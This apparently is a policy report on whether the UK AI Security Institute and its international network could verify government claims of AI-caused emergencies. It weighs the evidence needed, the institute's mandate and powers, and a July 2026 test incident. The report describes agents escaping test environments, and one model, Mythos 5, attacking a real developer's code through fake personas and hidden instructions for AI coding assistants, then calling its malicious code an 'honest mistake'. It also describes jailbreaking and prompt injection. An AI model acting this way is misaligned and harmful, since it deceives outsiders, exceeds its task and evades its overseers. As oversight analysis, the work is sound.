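# Whether the AI Safety Institute network could verify claimed AI emergencies

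## What checking a claimed AI emergency requires, and who the institutes are

AI safety institutes are government offices that test advanced AI models and study the risks they pose. The United Kingdom set up the first in 2023, and in November 2024 ten jurisdictions linked theirs in an international network. Most of their work is finding out what a new model can do, often before its developer releases it. Governments and the public may also come to want the institutes to check claimed AI emergencies. A *claimed AI emergency* is a public statement by a government or company that an AI system has caused serious harm, or is about to, and that the harm calls for exceptional measures. A *verifier* is a body that examines the evidence for such a claim and says publicly how far the evidence supports it. It is an open question whether the institutes could act as verifiers and whether anyone would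 believe them.

Suppose a government announces that an AI system has attacked the national power grid. The government holds or can obtain the grid operator's records, the intelligence reports and the findings of its own cyber agency. If parliament and the public believe the announcement, the government may gain powers to ration electricity, seize computers or order companies to switch off their models. The announcement may well be true, but outsiders have no way of knowing. Believing a false claim would give the government powers that nobody needed, while doubting a true one would waste days in which a response would have helped.

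Governments already make smaller claims of this kind. On the night of Thursday 26 November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits, detected an intrusion attempt and took services offline. *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reported that the department confirmed a deliberate attack that Saturday but disclosed nothing about its source. On Monday, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack. According to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026), he first said that the "speed and nature" of the activity pointed to AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was "confirming" it. His office kept to the first, weaker claim. Nobody in government named the agency behind the assessment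 or said whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

Canada's foreign minister, Anita Anand, made a similar claim the same day about a breach of the country's online export-control system. In Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026), she said the breach "appears" to be the work of malicious actors with AI-enabled tools, but offered no evidence.

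Neither claim came with a demand for special powers. Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of departments' cyber defences. But the claim did have a political use. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham used the same hearing to set out principles for an AI agreement among the G20 countries, including independent verification of AI development. Burnham also said that November had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. That figure is hard to assess without knowing how officials decide that an attack is AI-assisted. The claim about the DWP may still be right, since the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, had reported a marked rise in such attacks shortly before.

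### Five questions and where the evidence lies

An AI *model* is the program at the core of a product such as a chatbot. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, which a developer adjusts using huge amounts of data until the program turns inputs into useful outputs. An AI *agent* is a system that uses one or more models to pursue a goal over many steps with little human instruction. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between handling a task, which may need a single exchange, and pursuing a goal, for which an agent plans, acts, looks at the result and tries again. To act, an agent needs tools, such as a web browser or access to a bank account, and *scaffolding*, the code that passes information between the model and the tools. An agent therefore leaves a long trail of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory entries for an investigator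 to study, possibly spread over several companies' machines, whereas a chatbot's bad answer may involve only one input and one output.

To check a claimed emergency, a verifier has to establish whether the harm occurred, whether an AI system was involved, which system it was, whether it acted on its own or on someone's orders, and whether the danger is continuing. A government can be right about the harm and wrong about everything else, so a single verdict of "true" or "false" would hide most of what matters.

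Evidence of harm comes mainly from the victim. For a power grid, that means the operator's control-system logs, records of network traffic and information about who lost electricity. Data theft is harder to establish than a blackout. The DWP said it had no evidence of lost customer data, although some affected systems held personal data, and on 1 December Martin reported that the matter was still unclear.

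The victim's logs also give the first clues about AI involvement, but these are weaker. They record what an intruder did and how fast, but seldom which tools the intruder used. Speed alone doesn't show that an AI agent was involved, because an ordinary automated script can also work faster than a human team. The method of attack may not help either, since the NCSC stressed that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing exploited no new weaknesses. "Speed and nature" might therefore be good or poor evidence, depending on details that Burnham did not give.

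An investigator usually needs the developer's help to identify the AI system behind an incident. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its own infrastructure without outside help. It also concluded on its own, in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion from end to end. After days of speculation, OpenAI announced on 21 July that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped a test environment during an internal test of hacking ability, as ITPro reported in *An unprecedented cyber incident*. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributed the intrusion primarily to a research model that it had never released.

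That admission is easy to believe because it did not help OpenAI. A denial would be much harder to check. Some attackers also leave no usage records with any developer, because they run a downloadable model on their own machines.

The best evidence of whether an agent acted on orders is its *activity log*, a record of the agent's inputs and outputs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the contents of a full log as the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, any web pages or files the agent read, the model's written reasoning, its actions and the time of each. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that investigators can use such a log to tie an agent's behaviour to particular choices by a user. The company that runs the agent may keep a log that helps explain the agent's behaviour as a whole, and a company that provides a tool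 may keep one that helps explain the tool's effects.

Even a good log may not settle whether an agent was following orders or acting on its own. *Prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent will read, falls between the two. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they wanted the logs, the reasoning traces and the history of Microsoft's defences, though they caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. Whether someone directed the agent matters a good deal for policy, because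 police can look for suspects if a criminal gang was behind the attack, but every other copy of the model is a potential hazard if the agent attacked unprompted.

The last question, whether the danger continues, needs evidence from both the victim and the agent's developer or operator. The victim can say whether the intruder is still in its network. Only the developer or operator is likely to know whether the agent has stopped and what else it affected. OpenAI's investigation, for example, identified further third parties whose exposed credentials its agents had used in the attack. The case for exceptional powers depends on this answer more than on any other, because powers granted after the danger has passed come too late to prevent harm.

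All of this evidence can disappear. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its rules. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store none of this data. The EU's AI Act provides for logs to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues object that the Act does not specify which tool calls or memory entries a log must contain, and that a slow-building attack may go unnoticed for longer than six months. The EU has also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

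### Testing a model and investigating an event

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do. The UK institute, called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, examines, among other things, how much AI systems can help with cyberattacks and whether they can copy themselves or evade human control. In *pre-deployment testing*, an outside body runs such evaluations before the developer releases the model.

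An investigator studies an event that happened once, in a setting someone else built, using whatever records other people kept, whereas an evaluator chooses the tasks, builds the environment, records everything and can repeat the test many times. Pustozerova and colleagues add a difficulty specific to agents, which assemble their tools, data sources and helper programs as they run, so the conditions that led to an incident may never have existed during testing. The machines involved may have inconsistent clocks, and the people involved may give different accounts. If the case could end in court, the evidence also has to meet legal standards that don't apply to benchmark scores.

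Evaluation results can still help an investigator, mostly in judging whether a claim is plausible. If thorough testing finds that no current model can break into a certain kind of control system, there is good reason to doubt a government that blames one. But showing that a model can attack a grid does not prove that it did. Evaluations can also miss the relevant model altogether, since a developer may use a system internally that it never submits for pre-deployment testing. The main intruder at Hugging Face, for example, was an internal research model.

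The two kinds of work are most alike in a *replay*, in which investigators run a model again in a copy of the situation where the incident happened, to learn why it acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues explain that investigators need the exact version of the model, its settings, its scaffolding and sometimes access to its internal workings. They suggest the UK and US institutes' joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model before its release as one template for such access. Probably the best argument for giving the institutes the job is that they have already negotiated the kind of access a replay requires, although a developer may be less willing to grant it after a disaster than before a launch.

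### Six tests for a verifier

Six tests help to judge whether a body could do this work and be believed: mandate, access, competence, speed, independence and publication.

*Mandate* is the right to start an inquiry. A body passes if its head can open one the morning after the blackout without waiting for an invitation from a minister, who may be the person making the claim.

*Access* is the means to get evidence from whoever holds it. An investigator has access if they can order the grid operator and the developer to preserve their logs and hand them over, with a penalty for refusal. An investigator who relies on goodwill may get the same logs from a cooperative company but nothing from one with something to hide.

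*Competence* is the skill to read the evidence. The grid case requires people who know power-control systems and people who can rerun an agent and interpret its reasoning. Excellent AI researchers who had never seen a substation's logs would fail on the first question, even if they could answer the fourth.

*Speed* means an answer in days. A provisional finding within a week is fast enough, even if it establishes only that the outage was real and that AI was likely involved, without identifying the system. A thorough report eighteen months later would come too late, after the government had already used its powers.

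*Independence* means freedom from whoever makes the claim, so it depends on who the claimant is. An office that answers to a prime minister may be independent enough to check a company's announcement, but it is not independent enough to check the prime minister's own.

*Publication* is the right to release findings without the claimant's consent. A body passes this test if it can publish "we found no sign of an AI system" over a minister's objection. Sending that finding only to the minister, in a confidential memo, would leave the public no better informed.

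These requirements conflict to some extent. A government office will get access to secret evidence most easily, but will find it hardest to contradict the government or publish what it saw. A body with no ties to government or industry would be more credible, but might spend the first month asking for documents.

### The institutes

The UK launched its institute, which grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described it as the first state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety in the public interest. The document gave its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances, which is closer to forecasting than to accident investigation.

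Other governments followed, and the idea of a network took shape at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Italy and Germany had signed the Seoul statement and were potential members, but in September the United States announced that Kenya would take the last place. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten founding members: the European Commission and the governments of the United Kingdom, France, the United States, Canada, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

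The members call themselves "technical organisations" in their mission statement, and most are research offices inside ministries. The US centre, for example, belongs to the Commerce Department. The European Commission's AI Office is the main exception because it also enforces law. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to it.

The case for using the institutes rests on the resources they already have, and the UK's AI Security Institute has the most. In mid-2026 it listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, priority use of government supercomputers and access to leading models before release. Many of its researchers came from the companies whose models they test. A verifier would probably also have to read classified material, which requires security clearances. The institute recruits from the national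 security community, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

National cyber agencies are the obvious alternative. The DWP turned to the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre after the November attack, and such agencies surely know more about intrusions than the institutes do. But their expertise is mainly in evidence from the victim's side. Evidence of which system acted, and on whose orders, lies with the model and its developer, where the institutes have better connections. The institutes mostly lack legal force, though. The UK institute has no compulsory powers, meaning it has no legal right to demand documents, testimony or access under threat of penalty.

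The UK institute has also moved closer to the prime minister. In July 2026 Burnham's government broke up the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office along with responsibility for AI strategy, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. At the hearing on 30 November, Burnham quoted a letter from the institute in support of the plan for a G20 agreement. The passages that The Straits Times reported deal with the pace of AI development and the limits of current safety techniques. The government has not said whether the institute had any part in judging the attack on the DWP.

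## The UK AI Security Institute: expert staff without legal powers

The UK institute is a directorate within the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. No Act of Parliament sets out its duties or guarantees its independence from ministers. As with any directorate, the government chooses who runs it. The current directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which Burnham quoted to MPs on 30 November.

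The institute's leadership overlaps with the prime minister's staff. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She left both full-time jobs to become the institute's vice-chair and the security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Taskforce leads the government's wider work on AI and reports directly to the prime minister, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Its head, Ollie Ilott, works in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

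The institute is well funded compared with its peers. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, the government has backed it with £360 million, while the US centre was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down much higher pay at AI companies. The November Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the Prime Minister's Office did not say in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) how much of it the institute would get.

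### From safety to security

The institute has worked with the intelligence agencies for most of its existence, and its renaming in 2025 brought it closer to them. On 14 February that year Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) says the new mandate added AI-enabled cyber threats, offensive AI capabilities and hostile uses of AI to the original work on model safety. The government also announced a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study how criminals use AI for fraud, child sexual abuse and other crimes. The institute also partnered with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm.

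The institute also dropped bias and freedom of speech from its focus at that time. Kyle called the change a logical next step and said the institute's work would stay the same, which is hard to reconcile with dropping those subjects. The loss was probably small, since most of its researchers already worked on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the AI industry, replied the same month. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), welcomed the possibility that the UK institute might examine frontier models used in defence, where an adversary could extract sensitive training data or exploit flaws in the models. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear such systems for use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators free from the influence of industry partnerships.

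The new remit could make the institute better at checking emergency claims but less willing to dispute them. Working with police and defence scientists will give it more staff with security clearance and a better idea of how real attackers behave, which should help it judge whether an AI system was involved in an intrusion. But a claim about an AI attack will often rest on an assessment by the same agencies, and the institute has a reason not to contradict them in public because it needs their cooperation every week. The dropped subjects could also matter if a government announced an emergency over AI-generated disinformation. The institute still has a team studying how AI influences people, but someone would also have to ask whether the supposed disinformation was legitimate political speech.

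The change probably makes the institute better at finding out what happened but worse at convincing sceptics that it investigated honestly.

### How the institute gets a model

A test starts with a voluntary agreement. For example, the AI Security Institute has a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on research. Such memoranda normally record what the parties intend to do but do not create legally enforceable duties.

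Developers decide which models to offer the institute and when. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving the institute their recent core frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). This access does not necessarily include internal models like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

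Once it has a model, the institute can do things that ordinary customers cannot. In its cyber tests of July 2026, it ran models with the developers' cyber filters switched off to measure their maximum capabilities. But according to The Star, the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train the leading models, while the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts could be right if the companies discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details, which an investigator would want when trying to explain why an agent attacked someone.

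The institute's testing can be adversarial. In May 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four of its experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, so the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts. It eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute reports such weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back.

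Neither the institute nor the developer has a legal duty to publish the results. The institute publishes a good deal of research but shares much of its work only with certain government agencies and companies. No law entitles it to publish over a developer's objection, so in practice publication depends on what the two sides agree and what ministers will accept. Other evaluators face similar limits. The Labour MP Liam Byrne told the prime minister at the 30 November hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, transcript).

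The arrangement worked well in April 2026, when the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had announced Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Its cyber tests that spring included a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

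Results like these make it plausible that an AI agent could carry out a long intrusion. They also provide a benchmark for assessing Burnham's remark about the "speed and nature" of the DWP attack. If the logs showed that an intruder had completed in one hour a varied series of steps that would take an expert 20 hours, and had adapted to obstacles along the way, a simple script would be an unlikely explanation. The institute could say so publicly without naming the model, but only if someone gave it the logs.

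The arrangement broke down in September 2026 for reasons that had little to do with the institute. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) says the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter justification, "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

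British officials spent the following weeks lobbying the companies and the US government, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that the institute could no longer assume it would have access.

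A seventeen-day delay is tolerable for a product launch, but a verifier that has to report within a week would miss its deadline. A foreign government would also have an even stronger motive to interfere if one of its own companies were accused of causing a disaster.

### What the law allows

The institute cannot compel a company to submit a model or to preserve or hand over an agent's logs. It cannot summon an engineer to give evidence or stop a release if it finds something alarming. It can ask for these things, and it can warn the developer and ministers.

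The institute also has no obvious way of hearing about incidents. On 18 March 2026 a parliamentarian asked the government what mechanisms existed for the institute to receive "systematic information" about incidents involving autonomous or adaptive AI systems in critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied nine days later by describing the institute's collaboration with AI developers, the model vulnerabilities it had found, its research on loss of control and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment research. He added that the institute shared its insights with government departments to help manage risks to infrastructure.

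The parliamentarian had asked about information from infrastructure operators, but Narayan described information passing from developers to the institute and from the institute to departments. He named no channel for reports from operators, so on this evidence the institute might learn of a suspicious blackout from the news. The NCSC may pass on such reports informally, but Narayan did not mention that.

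By October the government had accepted that it needed a plan. Narayan told Parliament that officials were working with the NCSC and the institute on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and called this "the first steps". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published six weeks before the DWP attack, warned that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

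Other parts of the British state have compulsory powers, and the institute could in principle rely on them. The strongest belong to a statutory inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005. Its chair can order people to testify and produce documents, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence. The Act also allows for expert assessors to assist the inquiry, so the institute's researchers could examine a developer's logs under the chair's authority.

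Only a minister can open such an inquiry, however. The minister also appoints the chair, sets the terms of reference and can restrict what the inquiry publishes. This control is a serious defect if the minister's own government has made the disputed claim. The chair's orders would also be hard to enforce against a company whose staff and servers are in California. Public inquiries usually take years, so one would be better suited to a review after the emergency than a check during it.

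The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, might be faster. It can demand information by formal notice without waiting for a minister, and its remit covers government departments as well as companies. After the summer's incidents, the ICO said it was monitoring developments closely and in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to IT Pro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. The DWP attack affected systems that held personal data, so the ICO would have grounds to ask questions, and it could seek the institute's help with the answers. But its powers concern personal data, and an attack on a power station's control system might involve none.

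The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October, may offer a new route. It toughens security rules for essential services, brings data centres and managed IT providers into scope and requires firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan wanted the bill to help ensure that "serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed" (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents occur, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow.

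This could eventually give someone the power to demand an agent's logs, but that power might go to ministers or existing regulators, leaving the institute as a technical adviser at best. Government services are outside the bill for now, and after the DWP attack, ministers promised only to review whether to include them. The government also plans to limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. That would leave out Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, four of the network's ten founding members.

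### Whether to make testing compulsory

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The new government stated a similar intention in the King's Speech that July, but repeatedly delayed the bill. By August 2026 it had still not announced compulsory pre-deployment testing, and incidents at several companies had revived the question of whether to require it.

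Narayan defended the voluntary system that month. He told Reuters that the government would "of course" look at regulation if it seemed likely to help, but that he cared more about public safety than about "obsessing only with the mechanism". He called Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique", shared only by the United States.

His best argument is that the system has produced results. The institute has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and developers have fixed many of the vulnerabilities it reported before release. A company that volunteers a model may also switch off its filters and send engineers to help, while one acting under legal orders might provide only the minimum required. American developers might respond to a British mandate by releasing their models later in Britain, or not at all. Any statute would also have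 to define what to test. eWeek points out that a law covering only the underlying model could miss dangers that appear when an agent has tools, passwords and network access.

Supporters of a statute can argue from the events of September that a system Washington can suspend with a phone call is a weak basis for national security. Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called in October for more model testing. A legal duty would also treat companies alike, since at present a developer that cooperates takes on burdens that a less scrupulous rival avoids.

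It is less clear that a British law would have prevented the September interruption. Parliament could ban companies from selling untested models in Britain, but it could not make the White House withdraw its request. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands from the two governments and might well have obeyed the American one. How much a law would strengthen Britain's bargaining position depends mainly on how much the companies value British customers.

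In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The comparison supports hiring experts, which Britain has done. But the Factory Act of 1833 also gave its four inspectors a legal right to enter mills and question the people inside. The institute has many more experts but no such right. Narayan also promised in the speech to "legislate wherever necessary", which went further than his remarks in August.

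Most of this debate concerns access to models before release, while verifying a claimed emergency requires records of the incident. A duty to submit models would help the institute know what they can do, but it would not give anyone the logs of an incident six months after release, and it might not cover a model that the developer never meant to release. A verifier would gain more from a narrower law requiring companies to preserve their records after a serious incident and give them to an independent investigator. Such a law would still depend on someone noticing the incident. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that compulsory reporting would achieve little unless organisations also monitored what their agents were doing. She cited an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to come to light.

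The institute could also be useful without new powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it rely less on early access to models and work more on verification and on ways to identify agents and trace their actions. Such tools would help determine which system carried out an attack, one of the hardest things to establish. The two also argue that Britain could act as an honest broker because the institute belongs to neither AI superpower, though they caution against overstretching its technical staff.

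### The institute against the six tests

The institute lacks the necessary mandate. Its directors can study a model they already have, but they have no right to open an inquiry into an event, and a minister could tell them to stop. The Prime Minister's Office mentioned no role for the institute in the investigation and reviews that Burnham ordered after the DWP attack.

The institute partly meets the access criterion. Developers can give it more access than almost any other outside body gets, but they can also refuse to give it any. Its government colleagues may be able to supply the victim's records.

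The institute does best on competence. Few organisations could match it at rerunning an agent and working out what the agent could do. It has less experience of investigating events after the fact, but it seems to want more. In October 2026 it was advertising technical roles in "Agentic Controls and Forensics". It would need the NCSC and a power grid's own engineers to answer questions about the grid's control systems.

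The six days the institute spent on Mythos would meet the speed test, but that was a planned exercise with a cooperative developer. In an emergency, the institute could probably report within a week on a model it already had, but it could not promise a date if it first had to negotiate for the model or the logs.

The institute is independent enough to be a credible check on AI companies, even though it relies on their goodwill and recruits from them. It has taken some care over conflicts of interest. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The institute is not an independent check on the British government, because it is part of that government. Burnham has also given it a diplomatic role, since it is due to publish proposals for international AI standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

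The November letter is the most telling case on publication. The directors sent it to Burnham on Sunday 29 November. He read two passages aloud to MPs on Monday and released all four pages that afternoon. The directors wrote that AI might outpace human control but that they "remain highly uncertain", so they had not simply told him what he wanted to hear. But Burnham made the decision to publish, and the letter supported a policy he was about to announce. If the directors had written that they saw no sign of AI in the DWP attack, they would have had no legal right to publish the letter without his consent. The institute therefore fails the publication test for claims by its own government, and passes only in part for claims by companies.

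## The July 2026 incident in the UK institute's own tests

The UK institute (UK AISI) has already investigated AI agents that attacked outsiders, but it was running those agents itself. In late July 2026, it was testing how well seven AI models could break into simulated networks. In a few runs, agents went onto the real internet and tried to deceive people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute found the problem, stopped it, told the public a week later and published a study of the causes in October.

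### From the alert to the study of causes

The AI Security Institute had some warning from earlier cases of models cheating in its cyber tests, which it described in a post on 21 July. In the most extreme case, it reported, a setup error had made a test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

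Four days later, agents in another test began acting against outsiders. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a *cyber range*, a simulated network built for hacking exercises. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents therefore did not need to break out of their test environment, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of theirs before attacking Hugging Face.

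The most serious attack came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), from the Japanese technology site XenoSpectrum, the model first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the simulated network was getting software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and picked out a project there that belonged to a real developer with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 proposed a code change containing malicious instructions to that project. Security researchers call this a *supply-chain attack*, because the attacker reaches a target through software the target uses.

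The model then invented several people to press the developer to accept the change. It also planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. When another programmer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again, but the developer never accepted it.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. They had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

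The response to the alert was fast, but the misconduct had started up to three days earlier. The institute had no system for monitoring the agents' actions as they ran. Its general network monitoring detected the Tor traffic, and an agent that did the same things without Tor might have continued for longer. XenoSpectrum reports that the worst run continued until the model used up its allowance of text, so the shutdown may not have ended it.

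The institute published its incident report on 4 August, after telling GitHub and contacting other people affected. It admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests.

The institute kept working on the problem after pausing those tests. Within about five weeks of the incident, and before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, it tested whether the model would attack outsiders in the same way, this time using only simulated environments. Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

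On 1 October the institute announced that it could resume most testing. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how staff design the tests and their environments. The study of causes followed on 23 October, 87 days after the alert.

### Counting runs, actions and errors

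The institute ran its challenge 122 times, on an existing cyber range and a new one. It counted runs and actions separately, so its figures are easy to misread.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

UK AISI gives the totals and says both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure.

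Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, not separate attacks. The ten runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, but that rate may not reliably predict how often it would do so if the runs were isolated from one another.

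XenoSpectrum also mentions a different set of ten runs, all by Mythos 5, in which the instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In seven of those runs, the model tried to attack that network anyway. An impossible task may well push a model towards breaking rules, but the error can't be the whole explanation, because the institute also saw unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions.

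The institute found no resulting harm, while Anthropic writes that the agents' actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both can be right, because the agents sent deceptive messages to real people and left material on public sites, but nobody has confirmed that they got into a real system. A member of the public opened the suspect code, but in an isolated environment built for that purpose. The institute concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

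The finding of no harm is also less certain than the count of actions. The institute's records show what the agents sent, but some evidence of any damage would be on other people's machines.

### How the institute worked out what had happened

The institute knew from the start much of what a verifier would have to establish. It had launched the agents, so it knew that AI was involved and which model was behind each run. It could also end the immediate danger by switching the agents off. It still had to find out everything they had done and why.

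The institute had the agents' full activity logs, which it calls transcripts. Staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that they also looked for similar behaviour in about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, containing close to four million messages.

The institute could fairly easily tell the model's own initiative from its instructions because it had written them. It had told the agent to find the hidden data and not to give up if its first approach failed. It had neither asked the agent to contact or deceive anyone nor forbidden it to. The institute concluded that the deception was a by-product of the model's pursuit of its task. If a government announced that an AI system had "acted on its own", it could mean that the system had chosen its own method of reaching a goal set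 by people, or it could mean something far more alarming. Anyone trying to tell which would need to see the instructions.

The developers' help mattered most in working out why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. AI companies often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, written by a second model. For the October study, the institute had the full reasoning of every model it analysed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that summaries can mislead. When they used summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of transcripts, depending on the model, contained text that looked like a refusal to continue. The transcript of the original attack did too. They think the model writing the summaries introduced these refusals. An investigator who saw only the summary might have concluded that Mythos 5 had objected to the attack.

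Anthropic needed the institute's transcripts. The two agreed that a few researchers on each side could read them in full, while a larger group could see versions with sensitive details removed. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules and helped remove what they had left behind and notify the users they had approached.

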